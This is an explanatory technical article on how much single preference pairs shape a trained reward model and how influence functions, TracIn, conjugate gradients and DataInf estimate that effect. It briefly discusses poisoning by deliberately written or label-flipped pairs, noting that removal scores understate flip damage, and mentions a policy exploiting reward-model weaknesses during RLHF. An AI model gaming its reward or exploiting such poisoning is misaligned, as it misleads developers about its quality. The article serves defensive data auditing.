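# How much individual preference pairs influence a trained reward model, and how that influence is estimated

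## What does it mean for one preference pair to influence a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response's quality. Companies that build chatbots use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that changes a language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person or an AI system preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. A pair's influence is the difference between the trained reward model and the one that training would have produced without the pair or with a changed version of it.

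Developers care about the influence of individual pairs because faults enter the data through them. A tired annotator may click the wrong answer. Another may favour long answers, which biases every pair they label. Someone who wants to steer the model can submit comparisons written for that purpose. Nobody rereads a hundred thousand pairs, so an estimate of how much each one changed the model, and in which direction, would help reviewers decide which to check first.

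### From a comparison to a score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large open dataset collected by a team at NVIDIA. The prompts came from logs of real chatbot conversations, and two different language models answered each one. More than 6,400 annotators took part, with three to five rating each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team averaged the three ratings that agreed best into one label, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The released dataset has 40,476 samples, but the team excluded those that averaged to a tie from reward-model training.

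Preference datasets usually rely on fewer opinions per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, uses a dataset with four judgements per pair and draws one at random to imitate typical practice. One person's opinion then determines the label, and such opinions are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same responses again after three days and preferred the same response both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Language models can also do the judging. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, uses at least five of them to judge each pair. AI labels make large datasets affordable but have their own biases: Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses. Some datasets are far larger than NVIDIA's, including a private one of 2.4 million pairs mentioned in *Skywork-Reward-V2*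 (2025).

Developers commonly reduce annotators' answers to binary labels before training, even when the annotators used a graded scale, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert also points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that has a single output. The new layer combines the network's internal state at the end of the response into one score. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, that state is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

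Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(difference of their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The reward margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(reward margin).

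Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The table gives the loss for one pair at three margins, and the pair's pull at each. The pull is the slope of the loss, and it measures how strongly a training step pushes the margin up.

| Reward margin | Probability the model assigns to the label | Loss | Pull, 1 − σ(margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
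| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A pair that contradicts the current scores by two points therefore pulls about seven times as hard as one that agrees by two points. Mislabelled pairs often contradict the scores, which is one reason to expect that a few of them could matter.

The loss depends only on margins, which are the differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss, so the comparisons do not determine the absolute level of a score. It therefore makes little sense to ask how far a pair raised the score of one response alone, and a pair's influence is better measured by its effect on margins or on quantities computed from them.

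Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model's earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. An error that one preference pair introduces into the scores may matter more after this stage, because the algorithm favours responses that score higher than they should. Much recent work in mathematics and programming replaces the learned reward with automatic checks, but Wang and colleagues argue that human preferences remain necessary where no rule can check the answer, as with an engaging story.

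Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective and showed that a language model which maximises it already contains the reward. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) the probability under the model before this training, and β the strength of the penalty. The implicit reward is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], up to a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels in every margin. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this reward put in:

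loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Researchers can therefore study a pair's influence under DPO as they would for a reward model, and much of the evidence comes from such work. But DPO changes the weights of the model that writes the answers, so DPO results do not necessarily apply to reward models.

### Influence as a counterfactual

To define influence, we have to specify what changes, what stays the same and what we measure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected change in a measured behaviour caused by an intervention on one training example, under a specified training process.

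The intervention on a preference pair can be a removal, an addition or a label flip, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses. Removing a pair takes away its pull on training, 1 − σ(margin). Flipping it also adds a pull of σ(margin) in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. At a margin of 2, a flip therefore disturbs training about eight times as much as a removal (1 against 0.119), while at a margin of −2 the two effects are nearly equal. These figures cover only the initial effect, before the pulls of the other pairs change as a result. Even so, studies of label-flipping attacks and studies of pair deletion may disagree about which pairs matter most.

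The training procedure includes everything else: the starting network, the remaining data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed pairs from a set of summary comparisons and retrained the reward model from the same starting point with identical settings, so that the missing pairs were the only deliberate difference. They made three passes over the data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained their reward models for four passes, whereas Lambert says the most common practice is a single pass, to avoid overfitting. Training for several passes probably gives an unusual pair more chance to affect the model.

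Both teams trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a network's original weight matrices fixed and adds to some of them the product of two much smaller matrices. Training adjusts only these smaller matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that this can cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10,000. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias added weights amounting to about 0.12% of the total and estimated influence only through those weights.

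Whether a pair is useful can even depend on the starting network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated influence for language models under DPO and concluded that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. If so, a list of "bad pairs" is specific to both the dataset and the model.

The measurement might be the loss over a validation set (a collection of trusted comparisons), the margin on one probe comparison, or accuracy on a benchmark. For a single probe, loss and margin give the same ranking of training pairs, because the loss falls whenever the margin rises. Over many comparisons, the loss can rise even as the average margin grows. This happened when Zhang and colleagues continued DPO training on the one-third of their pairs with the most favourable influence estimates. The average margin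 on held-out pairs kept growing, while the loss on them first fell and then rose. Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is above or below zero, so most single training pairs probably have no effect on it.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model's score depends only on correctness, which adds 2 points, and length, which subtracts 1 point per extra paragraph. In a new training pair, the chosen response is correct and two paragraphs longer than the rejected one, which is wrong. The margin is 2 − 2 = 0, so the pull is 0.5. One training step of size 0.2 raises the weight on correctness by 0.1, to 2.1, and the weight on length by 0.2, to −0.8.

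In one probe comparison, a correct answer should beat a wrong one of equal length. The preference pair helps here, raising the margin from 2 to 2.1 and lowering the loss from 0.127 to 0.116. In a second probe, a correct answer should beat an equally correct one padded with an extra paragraph. The same pair hurts here, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.8 and raising the loss from 0.313 to 0.371. Accuracy stays at 100% on both probes. On a validation set with equal numbers of the two kinds, the pair is harmful overall. It becomes helpful once correct-against-wrong comparisons outnumber padding comparisons by a little more than five to one.

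Min and colleagues use this dependence on the validation set. They argue that if the set favours concise answers, influence estimates can identify the training pairs whose annotators simply preferred length. The dependence also means that a bad score doesn't prove a label is mistaken. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise and values. The standard Bradley-Terry model treats them all as one person. An honest minority judgement can look harmful because it conflicts with a validation set that reflects the majority.

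Such disagreements can remain even when both influence methods are accurate, because the methods may measure different things. Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier of clothing images that was simple enough to calculate the counterfactuals accurately. The ranking of training examples changed significantly when they measured influence on the raw score for a class instead of the loss on an image. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also led to different rankings. This setting is far from preference data, but the point applies to influence methods in general.

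### The leave-one-out effect and its sign

The plainest version of the counterfactual is to remove one pair and retrain the model from the start. For a chosen measurement, the leave-one-out effect of a pair is

(value after training without the pair) − (value after training with it).

Measuring the influence of each of 100,000 pairs by leave-one-out retraining requires training 100,001 reward models, one on the full data and one with each pair removed. If each run took an hour, one machine would need more than eleven years. The order of the data and the random starting values of new weights also change the result, and the effect of one pair in 100,000 may well be smaller than that change. Averaging over ten random seeds would take 1,000,010 runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes leave-one-out retraining as typically infeasible. An influence function avoids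 the retraining by estimating the effect from gradients and curvature at the trained model.

Papers use different sign conventions. The definition above subtracts in the same order as *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, while Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. An influence score estimates how the validation loss changes when a pair receives slightly more weight, rather than when it is removed. Throughout, a positive influence score means that extra weight on the pair raises the validation loss, so the pair does harm, and a negative score means that it helps. A harmful pair therefore has a positive influence score but a negative leave-one-out effect on validation loss, because removing the pair lowers the loss. Min and colleagues and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use the same convention for influence scores, but Zhang and colleagues give helpful pairs the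 high scores, so their signs need reversing.

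## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one pair?

An influence function estimates how deleting a pair would change the trained weights, without retraining the model. The analyst calculates a derivative, which is how fast the weights would change if the pair counted slightly more in the loss, and extrapolates from it to the effect of deleting the pair. The calculation uses only the model trained on the full data.

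Influence functions come from statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data, and used it to study how robust the estimate is to small changes. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, applied it to linear regression, where a few cases can determine the fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, where they mention that Cook and Weisberg worked with 24 cases and 10 parameters. Min and colleagues derived their formula for reward models by putting the preference loss into Koh and Liang's formula.

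### From extra weight to an influence score

Let θ stand for all the weights that training adjusts, and ℓⱼ(θ) for the loss on pair j. The trained weights θ̂ minimise the total loss, which is the sum over all n pairs. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. At a minimum the total slope is zero in every direction, so the gradients of the individual pairs cancel:

Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) = 0.

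Every pair still pushes the weights in some direction, but the pushes balance. Now let pair i count 1 + ε times instead of once. The balance shifts slightly, and the new optimum θ̂(ε) satisfies

Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This equation holds for every small ε, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to ε at ε = 0. The sum changes only because the weights move, and it contributes H · dθ̂/dε. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The other term contributes ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Together they must equal zero, which gives

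dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

The minus sign appears because giving a pair extra weight moves the model in the direction that lowers the loss on that pair. The Hessian measures curvature, which is how quickly the total loss rises as the model's weights leave the optimum. When many pairs constrain the model's weights in some direction, the curvature is high and H⁻¹ makes the movement in that direction small. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

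The last step converts the movement of the weights into a change in the validation loss L_val. By the chain rule,

influence score = dL_val/dε = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The superscript T means that the two lists on either side of H⁻¹ combine into a single number, as in a dot product. Only ∇ℓᵢ differs between training pairs, so the product of H⁻¹ and the validation gradient needs to be computed only once.

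Removing the pair corresponds to ε = −1, so the estimated leave-one-out effect on the validation loss is the influence score with its sign reversed. Koh and Liang average the training loss over the n examples instead of summing it. Removal then means ε = −1/n and the scores are n times larger, so the predicted effect is the same. Min and colleagues also sum the loss over the validation set, whereas Fein and Aranguiz-Dias average it. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by a constant factor, which doesn't change how the pairs rank within one dataset.

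The curvature term, H⁻¹, can change whether an example looks helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang showed this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. This was inevitable because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be either. When they included H⁻¹, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

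### The gradient of a preference pair

For a preference pair the loss is −log σ(reward margin). Let φ be the gradient of the reward margin, and from here on let σ without an argument mean the probability that the model assigns to the pair's given label. The chain rule yields

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ) φ, where φ = ∇(score of chosen) − ∇(score of rejected).

The number 1 − σ is the pull, which sets the strength of the push. The list φ sets its direction.

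The direction is easiest to interpret when training adjusts only the reward model's last layer. The score is then a weighted sum of features that the fixed layers compute, and φ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that the Bradley-Terry model then becomes logistic regression on these differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences.

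Features that the two responses share cancel in φ. If both answers are polite and contain the same factual error, the pair gives the last layer no information about either feature, even if the annotator strongly disliked the error. Two nearly identical responses produce a φ close to zero, so removing the pair or flipping its label will usually have little effect. When training adjusts the whole network, the components shared by the gradients of the two scores cancel in the same way.

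DPO has the same structure. In the formula Zhang and colleagues derive, φ is β times the difference between the gradients of log π(chosen) and log π(rejected). The reference model is fixed during training, so it does not appear in φ, but it still affects σ and therefore how strongly the pair pushes the parameters.

A pair that the model already fits has little removal influence because its gradient is small. At σ = 0.95, the gradient is scaled by 1 − σ, which is only 0.05. Pairs that contradict the model's scores have the largest gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the gradient as largest for pairs whose two responses get similar scores, but this is true only among pairs that the model ranks correctly.

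Similar scores matter for the curvature instead. With only the last layer trained, the Hessian is

H = Σⱼ σⱼ(1 − σⱼ) φⱼφⱼᵀ.

The factor σ(1 − σ) peaks at 0.25 when the two scores are equal and shrinks towards zero as the gap between them grows. Pairs with similar scores therefore do the most to limit how far the weights move when another pair changes. Shen and colleagues use the same matrix, which statisticians call the Fisher information, to choose which comparisons to send to annotators. They liken an uninformative comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player's ability.

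Putting the preference gradient into the influence formula gives, for a single validation pair v,

influence score = −(1 − σᵥ)(1 − σᵢ) φᵥᵀH⁻¹φᵢ.

The sign of φᵥᵀH⁻¹φᵢ alone determines whether the training pair helps or harms. The size of the score also depends on how well the model fits each pair. A validation pair at σᵥ = 0.05 has 19 times the weight of one at σᵥ = 0.95. The scores therefore depend mostly on the validation pairs that the model gets wrong, and a mislabelled validation pair can distort them badly.

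### Removing a pair and flipping its label

Koh and Liang extend the derivation from removing an example to altering it. They transfer weight from the original example to its altered version, and the same steps as before give

change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹(new gradient − old gradient).

We can use a derivative here even though a label has only two values, because only the amount of weight transferred from the original label to the flipped one has to vary smoothly. Koh and Liang note that the approximation therefore applies to discrete changes too.

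Flipping a label reverses the sign of the reward margin, and the gradient changes from −(1 − σ)φ to σφ. The difference is

σφ + (1 − σ)φ = φ.

The probability σ cancels, so a flip changes the gradient by exactly φ, matching the total change of 1 in the pull. *DIVINE* (2021), a paper on selecting diverse influential training points, uses the same identity for ordinary logistic regression, with the example's feature vector in place of φ.

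The two interventions move the weights in the same direction but by different amounts:

removal: change in weights ≈ −(1 − σ) H⁻¹φ

label flip: change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹φ

A flip thus has 1/(1 − σ) times the first-order effect of a removal, or 20 times at σ = 0.95.

Removal scores are therefore a poor guide to the damage a flip would do. A developer who protects only the pairs with the largest removal effects will neglect those that the model fits well. Yet an attacker who flips one of these moves the weights as far as one who flips a disputed pair with the same φ. Leaving the factor 1 − σᵢ out of the score ranks pairs by their vulnerability to flips.

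Other work on classifiers uses the same approach. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) gives a closed-form expression for how changing a training label affects the loss on a test example. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) estimates how much each possible relabelling would change one predicted probability, then adds up the largest effects until the total is enough to reverse the prediction.

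### An example with 100 pairs

A reward model with a single weight is simple enough that these estimates can be compared with exact answers. Suppose the two responses in each of 100 preference pairs differ in only one feature, such as whether they include a worked example. The chosen response has the feature in 80 pairs, and the rejected response has it in the other 20. The model gives a response a score of w if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The reward margin is then w in the 80 majority pairs and −w in the 20 dissenting pairs, so φ is 1 and −1 respectively.

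Training makes the predicted probability match the observed share, so σ(w) = 0.8 and w = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. At that point, each majority pair pulls w up with strength 0.2 and each dissenting pair pulls it down with strength 0.8. The pulls balance because 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8. The total curvature is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16.

The influence function estimates an intervention's effect by dividing the change in the push by 16. Recounting the pairs and recomputing the logarithm gives the exact effect.

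| Intervention on one pair | Estimated shift in w | Exact shift in w |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a dissenting pair | 0.8/16 = 0.0500 | ln(80/19) − ln 4 = 0.0513 |
| Remove a majority pair | −0.2/16 = −0.0125 | ln(79/20) − ln 4 = −0.0126 |
| Flip a dissenting pair | 1/16 = 0.0625 | ln(81/19) − ln 4 = 0.0637 |
| Flip a majority pair | −1/16 = −0.0625 | ln(79/21) − ln 4 = −0.0614 |

All four estimates are within 3% of the exact value. Removing a dissenting pair moves the weight four times as far as removing a majority pair. Flipping a pair has five times the estimated effect of removing it for a majority pair, but only 1.25 times for a dissenting pair.

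The errors have two sources. First, removing a pair also removes its share of the curvature, so the curvature is lower than the formula assumes and the true shift is larger. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, estimates of this kind usually understate large changes from deleting an observation. Second, the curvature varies with w, which causes errors even for a flip, where the number of pairs stays the same. The curvature is lower further from zero, so the formula understates the effect of flipping a dissenting pair, which moves w away from zero, and slightly overstates the effect of flipping a majority pair, which moves w towards zero.

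We can turn these shifts into influence scores using a validation pair in which the chosen response has the feature. The loss on this pair is 0.223 and its gradient is −0.2. A dissenting training pair has an influence score of 0.2 × 0.8/16 = 0.01, and the positive sign means the pair is harmful. Removing it lowers the validation loss to 0.213, as predicted. A majority pair has a score of −0.0025.

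If the rejected response in the validation pair has the feature instead, the dissenting training pair helps, with a score of −0.04. On a validation set with the same 80 to 20 split as the training data, the effects of the two kinds of validation pair cancel, and every training pair scores exactly zero.

The zero follows from the first step of the derivation, in which the trained weights minimise the training loss. The loss on a validation set with the same composition has zero gradient at those weights, so every pair's first-order score is zero. First-order scores therefore depend on how the validation data differ from the training data. If a developer sets aside a random part of the dataset for validation, these differences come from chance and overfitting, and the scores may provide little information about systematic labelling errors. More carefully labelled validation comparisons make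 the scores easier to interpret.

### Leverage

All 100 pairs in the example concern the same feature, so each has plenty of company. A pair that differs from the others can have far more effect. Statisticians measure this with leverage, which expresses how unusual φ is given the other pairs:

leverage hᵢ = σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) φᵢᵀH⁻¹φᵢ.

A pair's leverage is the fraction of the curvature along the pair's own direction that comes from the pair itself. In the lecture notes *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, Rodríguez credits Pregibon (1981) with extending this measure to logistic regression. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and each pair in the example has a leverage of 0.16/16 = 0.01. If there is no penalty on the weights and the pairs determine every weight, the leverages of all pairs add up to the number of weights. For a last layer with 4,096 weights fitted to 100,000 pairs, the average leverage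 would then be about 0.04.

The next table keeps the four-to-one split but makes the feature rarer. Each row shows how removing one dissenting pair changes w.

| Pairs that differ in the feature | Leverage of each | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by 1 − h | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (80 to 20) | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 10 (8 to 2) | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.693 |
| 5 (4 to 1) | 0.20 | 1.000 | 1.250 | unlimited |

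The estimated effect of one dissenting pair is ten times as large among ten pairs as among a hundred, but it is still well below the actual effect. With five pairs, removing the only dissenting pair leaves four that agree, so a larger w always fits them better and no finite weight is optimal. Preference datasets probably contain many features that only a handful of pairs cover, such as a rare language or a specialised topic.

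The fourth column divides the influence estimate by 1 − h to account for the curvature lost when the pair is removed. This correction gives the one-step Newton approximation, which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe as requiring slightly more computation and being more accurate for pairs with high leverage. They work with Bradley-Terry rankings of chatbots, where φ has a 1 for one chatbot, a −1 for its opponent and zeros elsewhere. The influence formula in their appendix has an extra factor of σ(1 − σ) that the standard derivation does not produce. Including it would change the 0.050 in the first row to 0.008.

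Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to predict who would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The problem was not obvious from the fitted weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

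A pair with high leverage can still have little effect. Rodríguez treats leverage as potential influence and recommends Cook's distance for measuring actual influence. Cook's distance compares the fitted weights with and without a case, and its one-step approximation grows with both the leverage and the square of the prediction error. A preference pair on a rare topic may have an entirely predictable label, so that removing the pair changes little. Flipping the label could still have a large effect, because the effect of a flip does not depend on 1 − σ.

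The removal score can also understate the influence of a pair with high leverage. Such a pair moves the fit towards its own label, which raises σ and reduces the pull used to compute the score. A mislabelled pair that the model has memorised over several passes may therefore score close to zero, even though the model would answer differently if it had never seen the pair. The factor 1 − h corrects only part of this error, as the ten-pair row shows.

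### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a loss that is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Such a loss has only one minimum, and its Hessian H has an inverse. The Bradley-Terry loss is strictly convex when training adjusts only the last layer and the feature differences φ between paired responses cover every direction. If training also adjusts earlier layers, the Hessian gains a term for each pair, −(1 − σ) times the second derivative of the reward margin, which can make the curvature negative in some directions.

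The derivation also assumes that training has reached the optimum, where the gradients sum to zero. The usual single pass over the data doesn't guarantee this, and for a flexible model the optimum may not exist. If some setting of the last layer ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, as with the four unanimous pairs above. Developers avoid this by stopping early or by penalising large weights. If they use a penalty, the derivation must include it in the loss.

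Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained about 1.2 million weights on roughly 8,500 preference pairs. In the last-layer formula, each pair adds curvature in only one direction, so by analogy 8,500 pairs would leave most of the 1.2 million directions flat. They made the Hessian invertible by adding 0.01 to each entry on its diagonal, which is called damping. Koh and Liang, who used the same value for an image classifier that had not converged, note that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights. Damping also limits how far a pair can move the model in a direction that no other pair constrains, so the scores of the most unusual pairs depend partly on the damping value.

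Finally, the change must be small, because a first derivative is exact only for an infinitesimal ε, and removal takes away the whole pair. Removing one ordinary pair from 100,000 is usually a small enough change, but removing a pair with high leverage may not be, and removing several pairs at once can add further errors.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, state that neural networks usually violate the conditions on convexity and convergence, so only a comparison with retraining can show how accurate the estimates are. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, avoid the requirement of a single optimum by considering a probability distribution over parameter values near those of the trained reward model. They calculate how giving one preference pair more weight would change the average loss across that distribution.

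## How are influence scores computed for reward models with billions of parameters?

The influence formula combines the validation gradient, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of one training pair. In a modern reward model, neither the Hessian nor the full set of training gradients fits in memory. Even with LoRA, Min and colleagues trained 42 million weights when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The Hessian has one row and one column for each of those weights, so at four bytes per entry it would fill about 7 petabytes. Inverting it would take more than twenty years on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second.

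A single gradient is manageable at 160 MB, but 100,000 of them take up 15.6 TB. Ordinary training avoids this problem because each step uses only the average gradient over a batch, while influence scores require a separate gradient for every pair. Each gradient is computed in a backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces the reward scores.

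Computing influence through only some of the weights reduces both problems. For a last layer with 4,096 weights, the Hessian takes up 67 MB, and the gradients can be computed from a forward pass alone. But the scores then miss any effect a pair has on the earlier layers. Researchers disagree about which layers to keep. An earlier study favoured the first ones, which turn words into vectors, but *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found the middle attention layers more informative in text classifiers of up to 7 billion parameters. In a small model trained with DPO, Zhang and colleagues found that influence may concentrate in certain layers or spread across all of them, so no fixed choice of layers looks safe.

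### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The cheapest way to deal with the Hessian is to replace it with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming equal curvature in every direction. This gives gradient similarity:

influence score ≈ −g_valᵀgᵢ,

where g_val is the gradient of the validation loss and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training pair i. The method takes one backward pass over the validation set and one over the training pairs. Each training gradient can be discarded as soon as its dot product is known.

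Without curvature, the score cannot reflect how many other pairs constrain the same weights. Suppose a reward model has one weight for each of 91 features, and the two responses in each of 1,000 preference pairs differ in a single feature. One common feature differs in 100 pairs, and each of the other 90 differs in ten. For every feature, the labels split four to one. A pair with the minority label then has a gradient of size 0.8 whichever feature it concerns, but the curvature is 16 for the common feature and 1.6 for a rare one. If the validation gradient is equally large for both features, gradient similarity gives a minority-label pair the same score on either feature, while the influence function gives it a score ten times as large on the rare one.

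Some researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine and so compares only their directions. The gradient for a preference pair is −(1 − σ)φ, so dividing by its length removes the factor 1 − σ, which is small when the model fits the pair well. A pair that the model fits almost perfectly can then score as high as one that contradicts the model.

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn, which applies gradient similarity at several points during training. A step of plain gradient descent on pair i, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −ηgᵢ and so changes the validation loss by about −η g_valᵀgᵢ. TracIn adds up these changes over checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training:

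influence score ≈ −Σₖ ηₖ g_val(θₖ)ᵀgᵢ(θₖ).

TracIn, which uses several checkpoints from training, does not require training to have reached an optimum. It also helps with mislabelled pairs that the model has memorised by the end of training, because those pairs had a stronger influence at early checkpoints. It requires a backward pass over all the data for every checkpoint. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight. Many papers use the name TracIn for a single-checkpoint version, which is the same as gradient similarity.

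### Conjugate gradients

A method can account for curvature without ever storing the Hessian. All it needs is the vector x = (H + λI)⁻¹g_val, where λ is the damping, and this vector is the solution of the equation

(H + λI)x = g_val.

An iterative solver finds x using only products of the Hessian with a vector p. To get such a product, the software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with p and differentiates the result. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

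Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used the conjugate gradient method on the LoRA weights of a reward model with 1 billion parameters. For each validation pair, their algorithm does the following:

1. Start with x = 0, and set both the residual r and the search direction p to the validation gradient.
2. Draw 20 training pairs at random and use them to compute h = Hp + λp.
3. Set α = rᵀr/pᵀh, add αp to x and subtract αh from r.
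4. Stop if r is close to zero. Otherwise compute β, the new rᵀr divided by the old one, replace p with r + βp and return to step 2.
5. Give each training pair i the score −xᵀgᵢ.

They repeated this for 100 validation pairs and averaged the scores. As written, the algorithm recomputes the roughly 8,500 training gradients for each validation pair, or about 850,000 backward passes in total. Storing the gradients for the 1.2 million trained weights instead would take about 41 GB. Solving once for the average validation gradient would give the same average scores, apart from solver error, with about a hundredth of the computation.

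Conjugate gradients chooses each search direction so that later steps do not undo earlier progress. This works only if the Hessian stays the same, and drawing 20 new pairs at every step changes it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes conjugate gradients as inherently a full-batch algorithm and gives this as the reason it is less common for neural networks. The method also needs positive curvature in every direction, which damping of 0.01 guarantees only if the Hessian's curvature is above −0.01 in every direction.

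LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang preferred, copes better with small batches. It starts from r₀ = g_val and repeats

rⱼ = g_val + (I − α(H + λI))rⱼ₋₁

with a small step size α. If α is small enough, αrⱼ approaches the required vector. According to Grosse and colleagues, accurate results often take thousands of iterations, each at least as expensive as a gradient. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, cut the computing time by up to 30.1% by choosing representative examples for the Hessian instead of random ones, but they tested this only on image classifiers.

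### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replaced the iterations with a formula. They treat each layer separately and make two further approximations. First, they replace the Hessian with the average of gⱼgⱼᵀ, the matrix that multiplies every entry of a training gradient by every other entry. This is justified for losses that are negative log-likelihoods, as the Bradley-Terry loss is. Then they swap the order of inverting and averaging:

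(average of gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ average of (gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The two sides are not equal in general, but each matrix on the right has a simple inverse, given by the Sherman-Morrison formula:

(gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − gⱼgⱼᵀ/(λ + gⱼᵀgⱼ)).

Putting this into the influence formula leaves only dot products:

influence score ≈ (1/λ)[average over j of (g_valᵀgⱼ)(gⱼᵀgᵢ)/(λ + gⱼᵀgⱼ) − g_valᵀgᵢ].

The last term is gradient similarity, and the average corrects it by discounting directions that many training gradients share. Computing all the scores takes two backward passes over the data. The first pass adds up the gradients gⱼ, each multiplied by g_valᵀgⱼ/(λ + gⱼᵀgⱼ). The second takes the dot product of each gradient with the combined vector. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights in a layer, whereas for exact inversion it grows with the cube of that number.

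On one text-classification dataset, DataInf took 13 seconds to compute 4,500 scores, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and 11,279 seconds for exact inversion. The model was RoBERTa-large, a small language model, with LoRA. On another dataset, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from exact inversion, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA. Kwon and colleagues ran LiSSA for only ten iterations, which may partly explain its low correlation. Their bound on DataInf's error grows with the square of the number of weights per layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA. They did not test it on preference data.

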